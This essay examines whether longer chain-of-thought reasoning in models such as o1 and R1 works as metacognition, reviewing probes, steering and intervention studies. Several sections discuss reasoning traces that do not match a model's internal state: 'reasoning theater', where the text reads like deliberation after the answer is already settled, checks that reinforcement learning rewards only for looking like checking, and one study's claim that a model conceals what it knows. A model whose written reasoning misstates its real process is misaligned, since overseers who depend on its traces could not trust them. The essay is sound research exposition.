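# Can longer chain-of-thought reasoning substitute for metacognition in reasoning models?

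## What are reasoning models, and what is metacognition?

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before its answer. Metacognition is psychologists' term for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, as when someone notices that a sum looks wrong and rechecks it. Reasoning models' chains of thought contain many passages that read like self-checking. For example, a model may write "wait" halfway through an equation, return to the first line and redo the algebra. Users can also pay for longer chains, which often end in better answers. This raises the question of whether the extra length does for a model what metacognition does for a person.

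### From next-token prediction to o1 and R1

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of writing. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that R1 is based on, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at this stage, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025).

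Each pass through the model involves a roughly fixed amount of computation. A model that writes intermediate steps before answering gets many more passes than one that answers at once, and every later token can draw on the steps already written. This is the usual explanation for the success of chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers introduced in 2022. Even a request as plain as "Let's think step by step" made models noticeably better at complex problems. The chains were fairly short and linear. As Marjanović and colleagues describe them, an ordinary model's chain often pursues a single approach, without verifying the answer or being able to change course if the approach fails. Researchers tried to compensate from outside the model, by adding verification steps to the prompt or by sampling many chains and choosing the most common answer.

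OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to produce longer, more wandering chains of thought. It used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and makes whatever led to good scores more probable. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI also said that o1 had learned to recognize and correct its mistakes, and to try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. Psychologists would class both abilities as metacognition. Outsiders couldn't check this claim because OpenAI published neither the raw chains nor the training recipe.

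When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published the model's chains of thought and its training method, but not the training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) also describes a preliminary version, R1-Zero, whose reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Neither part graded the reasoning itself. For mathematics, a simple rule compared the answer with the known solution, and for programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases.

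During training, the model writes 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* simplifies the reward to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so, within limits that keep the model from changing too fast. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

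The score applies to the whole attempt, so a sentence of self-checking gets credit whenever the attempt succeeds, whether or not the check helped. Over many thousands of questions, checks that catch errors should appear more often in successful attempts, so the method can favor them. It can also reinforce some text that only looks like checking.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning traces (the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer) also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became common, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Some of the growth came from a higher length limit. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that step.

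R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-sounding style, some of which human annotators had corrected, then ran further rounds of reinforcement learning and training on examples. The style of R1's traces therefore comes partly from text that people chose and edited, so a "hmm" in a trace may not be a sign of doubt.

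Other laboratories took up the approach quickly. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported that researchers were already trying to extend R1's methods beyond mathematics and coding. By late 2026, o1 and R1 are old models, and their successors include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models can also resume reasoning partway through a task. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes models that think between calls to external tools. The trace is still ordinary generated text. *What is reasoning*, an essay of August 2026, illustrates this with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose output format is public. Special markers separate the reasoning from the answer, and a program sends the two to different places, but the same model writes both the same way, one token at a time.

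### Longer traces, more traces and the effort setting

Test-time computation is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used in training. The two ways to increase it are sequential scaling, which makes a single reasoning trace longer, and parallel scaling, which generates several separate attempts and then chooses among them or takes a vote.

The o1 announcement reports a score of 74% on the AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. No attempt in a vote has access to the others, so the gain from voting can't come from a model reviewing its work. In the ranking, the scoring function judges the attempts from outside the trace. Such a judge is called a verifier, a term that also covers unit tests, proof checkers and second models.

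Producing a good answer and recognizing it are different abilities. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs, chose 50 using test cases and a scoring function, and earned 213 points. Choosing at random would have earned 156. With the limit raised to 10,000 submissions and no selection, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The model evidently wrote much better programs than the system could pick out. People also have trouble recognizing their better answers, and metacognition is supposed to help with this.

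"Longer thinking" mostly means sequential thinking, though the distinction has become less clear. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that Fable 5.2, at its higher settings in a coding product, sometimes started subagents (helper agents with their own tasks) to review its work. Those settings can therefore add review by another agent as well as more text.

Reasoning effort is how much a model thinks about a question, usually counted in tokens, and since o1 it has become a setting customers can change. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of technical documentation, lists five levels for Fable 5.2, from "low" to "max". The setting applies to everything the model writes, including tool calls, so lowering it affects more than the length of the reasoning trace. Anthropic warns that low effort makes Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, more likely to skip a search or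 a check in long agent prompts. Raising effort improves Fable 5.2's capability mostly up to "high", the third level, and gains above that are uneven and depend on the task.

The setting doesn't fix the length of a given trace. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at the lowest level and has no constraint on depth at the highest. OpenAI likewise tells developers that its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder on complex ones, whatever the setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in the manual for its testing software that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat the setting as a ceiling and may produce no reasoning on a prompt they judge easy, whereas GPT-6 Astra always reasons.

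How long a model thinks depends partly on a level that a person or program chooses in advance, and partly on the model's own behavior on each question. Only the model's own behavior could count as metacognition on its part, because a customer who selects "max" for a hard problem has already judged the difficulty himself.

### Monitoring and control

The psychologist John Flavell shaped the study of metacognition with an account he published in 1979. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) restates that account for machine-learning researchers. Flavell distinguished what people know about thinking from what they feel while doing it. The knowledge covers oneself (I'm careless with minus signs), the task (this kind of problem has a trick in it) and the available strategies (substituting the answer back will expose a slip). Feelings, such as a sense that the material is too hard,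 bring the relevant knowledge to mind, which helps people decide what to do.

Most later work on metacognition uses the framework in *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which splits thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, and the meta level holds a model of what the object level is doing. The object level has no model of the meta level. In monitoring, information about how the task is going passes from the object level to the meta level. In control, information passes the other way and can start, continue, change or end an activity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the framework to earlier work on feedback loops, in which a system compares its present state with a target state, acts on any discrepancy and then compares again.

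A student solving question 7 in a mathematics exam is doing object-level work. If her answer then seems too large and she puts her chance of being right at about even, she is monitoring that work. Deciding to redo the question by another method, because she has ten minutes left and only one short question to go, is control.

Nelson and Narens treat monitoring and control as logically independent. They describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. The student is in this position if she doubts her answer to question 7 but hands in the paper anyway. Her neighbor may do the reverse and recheck every answer because the teacher told the class to. He will catch some mistakes and look more careful than she does, but doubt plays no part in his checking. A language model that habitually ends every trace with "let me double-check" would be doing the same. To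 distinguish this habit from checking prompted by doubt, one has to see whether the model checks mainly the answers that need it.

Human metacognition is imperfect too. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, experimenters told people to keep studying each item until they were certain they would recall it on an upcoming test, but they recalled only 49% of the items. They may have misjudged how well they had learned the items (bad monitoring) or got bored and stopped studying (bad control), and we can't tell which from the score alone.

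Nelson and Narens were also wary of what people say about their own minds. They compared introspection to a telescope. An astronomer may trust what he sees through it, but a specialist in optics studies where the telescope is accurate and where it distorts. Nelson and Narens took the specialist's approach, treating people's reports as data to compare with what those people then did. Reasoning traces call for the same caution. When a model writes "I'm not sure about this step", we can find out how reliable such statements are only by comparing them with the model's actual errors.

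### What "substitute" means

A substitute for metacognition could be functional or mechanistic. A functional substitute produces the same useful changes in behavior, regardless of the internal process. A mechanistic substitute would need a separate process that monitors the reasoning, like the meta level in Nelson and Narens's framework.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of either term. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that metacognition has no agreed definition for language models and that the term is often used loosely for any model that revises its output. Some of the definitions they collected concern internal abilities, such as evaluating one's competence from internal representations. Others require visible results, such as a change of strategy that maintains performance when a task's demands change.

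*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's framework for assessing general intelligence, takes a functional approach. It defines metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them, but assesses what the system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. Oh and Gobet lean toward the view that the process matters too. They argue that systems which generate an answer and then verify it lack the stage in which a person sizes up a task and picks a strategy before starting. As evidence, they cite a finding that models which begin on a poor path lose nearly 20% in performance and seldom recover. This is a failure by the functional standard as well, but it doesn't establish that a separate monitoring stage is the only remedy, and Oh and Gobet offer no experiments with the stage they propose.

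The functional standard matters more to anyone who has to rely on a model's answers, and it's the one outsiders can apply to models whose inner workings are secret. More accurate answers aren't enough to meet it, since a longer trace may help simply because it contains more intermediate steps. The model's behavior has to better match its actual chance of being right or of making progress.

A model could achieve that fit in one respect and miss it in another, so each job that metacognition does for people needs a separate test. Correcting errors means finding wrong answers and replacing them without spoiling the right ones. Judging confidence means estimating the chance of being right, with estimates that rise and fall with actual accuracy. Allocating effort means using tokens on questions where they will help and stopping when they won't. Selecting a strategy includes dropping one that has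 failed. Selecting a tool means recognizing when a calculator or search engine will settle a question that more thought won't.

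## How could a written reasoning trace act as self-monitoring?

A language model reads back everything it writes, so a reasoning trace works as a kind of memory. If the model can read its earlier steps, it can also write an assessment of them, and that assessment then affects what it writes next. The argument is that traces could substitute for metacognition because monitoring and control would both happen in the writing, without a separate part of the network for either.

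### Catching a slip in 17 × 24

Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24 (the trace and its probabilities are invented). It has split the problem into 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 and has written "340 +". The next token should be the value of 17 × 4, which the network has to compute in a single pass. It gives "68" a probability of 80% and "58" a probability of 15%. The software picks tokens partly at random and happens to pick "58". The model can't delete it, so it continues from there and correctly adds 340 and 58 to get "398".

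At this point the model could write "The answer is" or "Wait". Say the software picks "Wait". In the text the model learned from, people who write "wait" usually then question something they have just said, so the word makes checking more likely to follow and a final answer less likely. The model writes "17 × 4 =" and this time gets "68". The trace now contains two values for the same product, which makes a correction likely, and the model ends with 340 + 68 = 408.

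Next-token prediction produced every step, including the correction. Whether the model was monitoring itself depends on why it wrote "Wait". Suppose the model does 100 such sums, gets 20 wrong at first, and writes "Wait" after 20 of the 100. If it does this at random, about 4 of the checks will fall on wrong sums. If it writes "Wait" after 12 of the wrong sums and 8 of the right ones, it will look no more careful to a reader, but it will check three times as many errors with the same number of checks. Only the second pattern is monitoring by the functional standard.

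The network may well have the information for the second pattern, because each pass can use the internal results of earlier passes as well as the words. In the example, those results strongly favor 68 where the text has 58, and a later pass could detect the mismatch.

Reinforcement learning could then teach the model to use it, by making "Wait" more likely after the kinds of mistakes that checking tends to fix. But R1-Zero's reward didn't penalize length, so a needless check reduced the reward only if it spoiled the answer. We should expect this kind of training to produce useful checks and leave many useless ones.

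### How much a longer trace can compute

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but a computation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent computations the network can do in sequence before it produces a token.

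If a transformer with a fixed number of layers is given a long enough list of instructions for rearranging five cups, it cannot name the final order at once, assuming some standard conjectures in complexity theory are true. If it can write down the order after every instruction, each pass has only one easy update to make. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved more generally that with T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. They also trained transformers on the cup problem (composing permutations) and similar ones, such as squaring a number repeatedly. The networks needed only a few layers when they wrote out the steps, but needed many layers or failed altogether when they didn't.

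In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the gain from a written trace depends on its length. They describe each written token as "a kind of recurrent state", meaning something the network can update and read back. For a question of n tokens, a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n (about 10 in base 2 when n is 1,000) adds little. With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a simple device that reads symbols one by one and tracks which of a fixed set of states it is in. With a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

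These theorems show that predicting only the next token doesn't by itself make a model too limited for self-monitoring. Solving a problem, testing the answer and trying again is an algorithm, and a transformer with ideal parameters and a slightly idealized design could carry it out in a long enough trace. The theorems don't guarantee that training will find those parameters.

The same theorems also support a rival explanation of why length helps. Long division needs many dependent steps too, and a model with more room for them will do better even if it never checks its work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), covers work consistent with this explanation. Reasoning models use about as many layers as the base models they came from (models that have had only the first, text-prediction stage of training). Their gains come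 from the longer text, not from deeper computation on each token.

### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* presents R1-Zero's "aha moment" as self-correction that nobody had taught the model. In the paper's example, a partly trained R1-Zero tries to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides, arrives at a fourth-degree equation, and then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. The excerpt stops there, before any new idea or final answer, so we can see that the model restarted but can't tell whether it had an insight.

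DeepSeek also counted uses of ten reflective words chosen by human experts, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of where reasoning models' "wait" comes from, points out that these are raw counts. R1-Zero's output was also getting longer during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it started from, on 500 mathematics problems. The average correct answer was about 620 characters long for the base model and about 4,970 for R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. If the text DeepSeek counted grew by as much, reflective words may have been no denser at the end of training than at the beginning.

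The word "wait" is different because R1-Zero hardly used it early in training. It appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and spiked after step 8,000. Longer responses alone can't easily explain this pattern, although doubling the length limit at step 8,200 may have contributed to the spike.

These phrases appear even before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Aha", "wait" and promises to verify the problem. In an answer about Pascal's triangle it produced "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This is presumably an imitation of how people write online, since an awkward silence serves no function for a network. Llama models often write "think again", while Qwen models tend to use phrases such as "double-check", and the researchers suspect that differences in training text explain this.

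They also found a flaw in the training method that can lengthen traces by itself. The method divides an attempt's score by its length, which penalizes each token less in a long wrong attempt than in a short one. For example, a wrong attempt with a score of −0.6 receives a penalty of 0.0006 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.00006 if it is 10,000 tokens long. Some of the growth in length that looked like a model learning to reflect may have come from this flaw.

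R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but reflection didn't reliably improve its accuracy. Liu, Chen and colleagues took questions on which the model sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate.

All this weakens the claim that self-monitoring emerged during training, but the borrowed phrases could still be useful. A child who picks up "let me double-check" from a teacher may at first say it at random and later learn when it helps. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude, from several studies of models' internal workings, that base models already have the mechanisms for backtracking and that further training mainly teaches them when to use them. Learning when to backtrack would be the important part, since timing distinguishes monitoring from habit.

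### One network as author and judge

The check on 17 × 4 worked because the slip happened by chance. The network already gave 68 the highest probability, so a second try would probably succeed. If it had learned that 17 × 4 is 58, it would have written 58 again, and the check would have made a wrong answer look better supported. Because the same network does both the calculation and the check, the two tend to go wrong on the same problems. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models criticized and revised their own answers. Their reasoning did not improve when nothing external indicated which answers needed revising.

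This is a serious limit, but people share it, which is why publishers employ proofreaders. It also affects some checks more than others. A model that redoes a calculation in the same way can easily repeat its mistake. Substituting a solution back into the original equation uses different steps, so a model that got the solution wrong may still do the check correctly.

Another objection is that the model has no separate process for deciding when to check. "Wait" comes out of the same calculation as every other token, so anything that affects this calculation can affect the checking. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested this by cutting the last 64 tokens from nearly complete traces and having the model regenerate them with different amounts of extra text in the prompt. With a long insertion, the model finished its reasoning in 46% of cases, compared with 21% without one, and it used words such as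 "wait" and "alternatively" less. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so a sound monitor would have triggered about as much checking in both cases.

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) observe in *Meta-R1* that reasoning models spend too many tokens on easy problems, keep making calculation slips and change strategy without good reason. They attribute these faults to the models' autoregressive design, which generates text one token at a time. They argue that this impedes self-monitoring and that the models lack the dedicated meta level in Nelson and Narens's framework.

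The faults are familiar, but a model that monitored itself badly would have them too. Dong and colleagues' remedy also counts against their claim that autoregressive generation prevents monitoring. They add a second language model to supervise the first, and the supervisor also writes one token at a time. If the supervisor can monitor, the problem would have to come from having one model both reason and monitor itself, or from how developers train it.

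Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against treating reasoning traces as thought. A person says "aha" after something changes in their head, but when R1 writes it, they argue, the model's next pass differs from the last only in having one more token in its input. They suspect that models' "hmm" and "wait a minute" imitate "cultural routines" in human writing.

In their most striking experiment, they trained some transformers on mazes paired with the search records of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and others on the same mazes paired with search records from different mazes. The second group found paths about as well as the first, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. So intermediate text can improve answers without meaning what it appears to mean.

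It is unclear how far this carries over to R1 or its successors. These were special-purpose networks, and the experimenters deliberately trained them on meaningless traces. A network that benefits from meaningless traces may still benefit from meaningful ones. Kambhampati and colleagues also limit their claim to whether users can interpret a trace, and they set aside research on how the tokens help the model. So a trace could mislead human readers and still help the model keep track of its work.

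### The functionalist reply

Functionalists, who define a mental process by what it does, can accept that the pass before "aha" and the pass after it differ by one token. One token can change everything that follows, as "Wait" did in the arithmetic example, and the model chose "Wait" by a calculation that had access to the entire trace. Functionalists would judge this calculation by whether it responds to errors and whether its result changes what the model does next.

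"Next-token prediction" describes the form of a network's output but places few limits on how the network computes it. Suppose a text contains a flawed proof, and a careful mathematician is about to comment on it. A network would best predict the comment by finding the flaw. Training on human text therefore rewards some ability to detect errors, and a model can apply this ability to its own reasoning trace as easily as to someone else's proof.

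Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked at a reasoning model's internal activity just before it wrote "wait". They found a small set of features, or recurring patterns of activity, that made the word more or less probable. Altering these features changed what the model did next. Depending on the feature, it would start again from the beginning, recall something it knew, express uncertainty or double-check. In that model, "wait" therefore follows an internal signal that also shapes what comes next, as control requires. This doesn't show monitoring, because a signal can steer a model toward checking without being any stronger when the model is wrong.

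*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) proposes a way to find Nelson and Narens's two levels inside one network. It likens the trace tokens to object-level work and the final-answer tokens to a meta level that reads and condenses that work. The study measured which parts of the trace the network attends to as it writes its answer. This establishes that the model reads its own work selectively, but it could do so to summarize the trace without judging whether the reasoning is correct.

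### What experiments can settle

Experiments can show when checks occur in a reasoning trace and what happens if researchers add or remove them. They will not show whether the trace is "really" thought, or whether one network can contain a separate meta level, because those questions depend mostly on definitions.

Counting how often "wait" appears in a trace isn't enough to identify self-monitoring, because the word has several uses. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through a trace and finds that it tends to jump at some point. Before the jump, "wait" usually introduces an alternative or extends the current line of thought, while afterward it tends to introduce verification or repetition. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines one trace on a fractions problem, in which "wait" appears 17 times. It rates the first two uses as productive,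 but the twelfth reopens a step the model had already confirmed and is followed by about 700 tokens of fruitless exploration.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) identifies cases in which models expressed doubt about their work and then corrected it, although the trace contained no contradiction or other concrete sign of error. The models may have been responding to information that wasn't in the written trace. Testing whether this is monitoring would also require counting how often they express the same doubt about correct work.

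Comparing accuracy with and without a change of approach can easily mislead. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models with R1's method and had GPT-4o label changes of approach in more than a million traces. GPT-4o found them in only about 6%. On mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 14% of the time when it changed approach and 33% when it didn't. The gap was still about 8 percentage points after allowing for differences between problems. They conclude that the changes are symptoms of instability rather than a mechanism for self-correction.

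The numbers don't prove this, though it may be true. People who see a doctor are sicker on average than people who don't, but not because the doctor made them sick. Similarly, a model that monitored itself well would change course mainly when its work was going badly, and it could show the same gap.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro avoided this difficulty by intervening directly. They ran the small Qwen model on each problem, then ran it again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32% to 41%. About 50,600 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gain was larger where the model had been most uncertain, as measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. Without the instruction, however, the model changed course less often on those uncertain mathematics problems than on the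 others. So it could benefit from reconsidering but was poor at deciding when to do it. Some of the gain may have come from the additional computation in the second run.

Researchers can also tamper with the words directly. They can prevent a model from writing "wait" by setting the word's probability to zero, as in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025). Or they can insert the word when the model is about to stop, a technique called budget forcing. If removing such words never reduced a model's accuracy, it would be hard to argue that the words function as self-monitoring. These tests require access to the raw trace and control over how the model writes it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show their main models' raw traces, so most of the evidence comes from open models, which are usually smaller or older than the best systems.

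## Does the trace show what the model knows about its own progress?

If a reasoning model monitors itself, some of its internal activity should vary with how well the reasoning is going. Researchers can look for this activity and then check whether the written trace agrees with it. The trace may express certainty while the internal activity indicates an error, or express doubt when that activity hasn't changed.

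### Reading correctness from inside the network

As a transformer processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. To build a probe that predicts whether an answer is correct, they record the activations at many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and adjust the probe until its predictions fit the labels. They test it on new answers. A probe can detect information that the model never uses.

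In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed six open reasoning models. Five were smaller models trained on R1's output. A long trace often states several answers before the final one. The researchers cut each trace where a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" opened a new line of reasoning, then had another language model find the answer in each piece and mark it right or wrong. The probe received only the activations at the end of each piece.

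The probes' scores are AUROCs, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a larger Qwen model, they scored above 0.9 on AIME problems, though the test used only 25. The probes' ratings also worked as probabilities, usually differing from the actual rate of right answers by 10 percentage points or less on average. But the probes didn't always work well on subjects they weren't trained on. One trained on school word problems scored 0.56 on the logic puzzles, barely better than guessing.

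Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to decide when the Llama model should stop. They ended each trace at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. This saved 24% of the tokens, while accuracy in mathematics fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. A 90% threshold saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. The activations therefore held a usable stopping signal, but the model kept writing. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks like monitoring without control, but the model had been trained to imitate R1's long traces, and nothing in that training rewarded brevity.

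### Hard questions and bad attempts

A probe could predict well whether an answer is right just by detecting how hard the question is, without any information about the attempt itself. Difficulty may also explain some of the tokens saved above, since stopping early on easy questions carries little risk. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is a cleaner test because it holds difficulty constant.

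*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, question difficulty accounted for most of what the activations predicted across questions, but the activations still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also found this separation in most of the ordinary language models they compared. They found no significant difference in their one reasoning model, a small relative of R1, but only 14 problems had produced both right and wrong attempts. There is still little evidence that probes in reasoning models detect bad attempts rather than hard questions.

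Yuan and colleagues also compared how well a small Qwen model's activations and its text predicted whether its final answer would be right. After the first step of reasoning, a probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that saw only the text of that step had 0.59. They describe the model as concealing what it knows, which seems too strong. The text classifier used word frequencies, so a careful reader might have found more in the same sentences, and a model isn't hiding a signal if it never learned to report it.

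### Reasoning theater

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked when a model settles on its final answer, right or wrong, and whether its trace shows this. They gave R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B multiple-choice questions and used three methods to predict each final answer from partial traces. The first was a probe that read the model's activations up to that point. The second, forced answering, cut off the trace and made the model choose immediately. The third was a monitor, another language model that read the text so far and named the answer the reasoning had settled on, if any. When the probe and forced answering predict the final answer long before the monitor does, Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative, because the text still reads like deliberation although the answer is already predictable.

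On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering predicted R1's choice well from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. For R1, the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement over the trace was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

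In one MMLU example, R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in the final choice was over 90% from the first step, but R1 wrote in the trace that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. In another example, R1 had to give the output of a line of Python code, and it leaned toward the Python 2 answer until it noticed that the question specified Python 3. The trace and the probe's prediction switched to the Python 3 answer at about the same time.

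Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, says in a summary also called *Reasoning Theater* that "performative" doesn't mean deceptive. It adds that a model rewarded only for accuracy may do well to keep reasoning when it is already confident. Similarly, a person who remembers an answer at once may sensibly read the other options too. But when the researchers stopped R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and 33% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, and kept at least 96% of its usual accuracy.

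Early commitment occurs in open-ended mathematics and logic problems as well as multiple-choice recall. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) included such problems, dropped those that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and forced an answer after every sentence of the trace. Typically a single sentence, on average near the middle of the trace, moved the model to its final answer, and the hedging and rechecking that followed didn't change it. The timing depended more on the model than on the problem's difficulty. One Gemma model usually settled on its answer after 13–23% of its tokens, compared with 43–68% for GPT-OSS 20B.

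### What a "wait" indicates

Boppana and colleagues used their monitor to mark every step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These moments made up 2.0% of steps in MMLU traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% in the other MMLU traces. They write in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a rough doubling of the rate is a much weaker pattern. Harder questions could also explain both the lower confidence and the higher rate.

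The timing of "waits" was even less consistent. The researchers looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer and checked whether a "wait" fell within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, "waits" were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere. On GPQA-Diamond they weren't, and in GPT-OSS they tended to come before the jump. Changing the ten-step window or the 20-point threshold changed the results substantially. A trace full of "waits" is therefore some evidence that the model is unsure about the question, but a particular "wait" doesn't reliably mark the point where its answer shifted.

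Altering a model's activations gives stronger evidence of a link between confidence and checking. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models that typically stated the same answer five to nine times before stopping. After each statement, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from the average for high ratings, which gave them a pattern they could add to the network's activations or remove from them.

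Removing the pattern just after an answer raised the probability of a word such as "wait" or "but" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points. Adding it continuously from partway through a trace shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Adding it from the first token was riskier, and one model's AIME score fell from 81% to 76%.

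Troitskii and colleagues found features before "wait" that could steer a model toward checking, but no evidence linked those features to doubt. The pattern here is derived from the model's own confidence ratings and also affects whether the model continues, so it connects a form of monitoring to control. It is less clear how much models rely on this pattern when researchers don't manipulate it, because its natural strength was associated with stopping in two of the models but not in the third. In some traces, the model also settled for an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem.

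### Can a model report and regulate its own activations?

In these experiments researchers read or altered the model's activations, whereas neurofeedback experiments test whether the model can do so itself. In the human version, a person watches a score computed from their own brain activity and learns to raise or lower it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are not reasoning models. They picked one pattern of activation and labeled sentences about moral and immoral behavior 0 or 1 by how strongly each evoked the pattern. They then showed the model many labeled examples.

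The model then had to label a new sentence, write a sentence that would earn a given label, or shift its activations while processing a sentence the researchers had chosen. It did best with a pattern that tracked morality. Among patterns without an obvious meaning, it did better with those that varied a lot from sentence to sentence. It was much worse at shifting its activations on a chosen sentence than at writing a new one. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their own activity.

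Even that may be too generous, because a model that sees kind acts labeled 1 and cruel acts labeled 0 can continue the series from the examples alone, without consulting its activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed this clue by making models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with only a score and an instruction to maximize it. Across four models and three sets of sentences, the study found only small and inconsistent effects.

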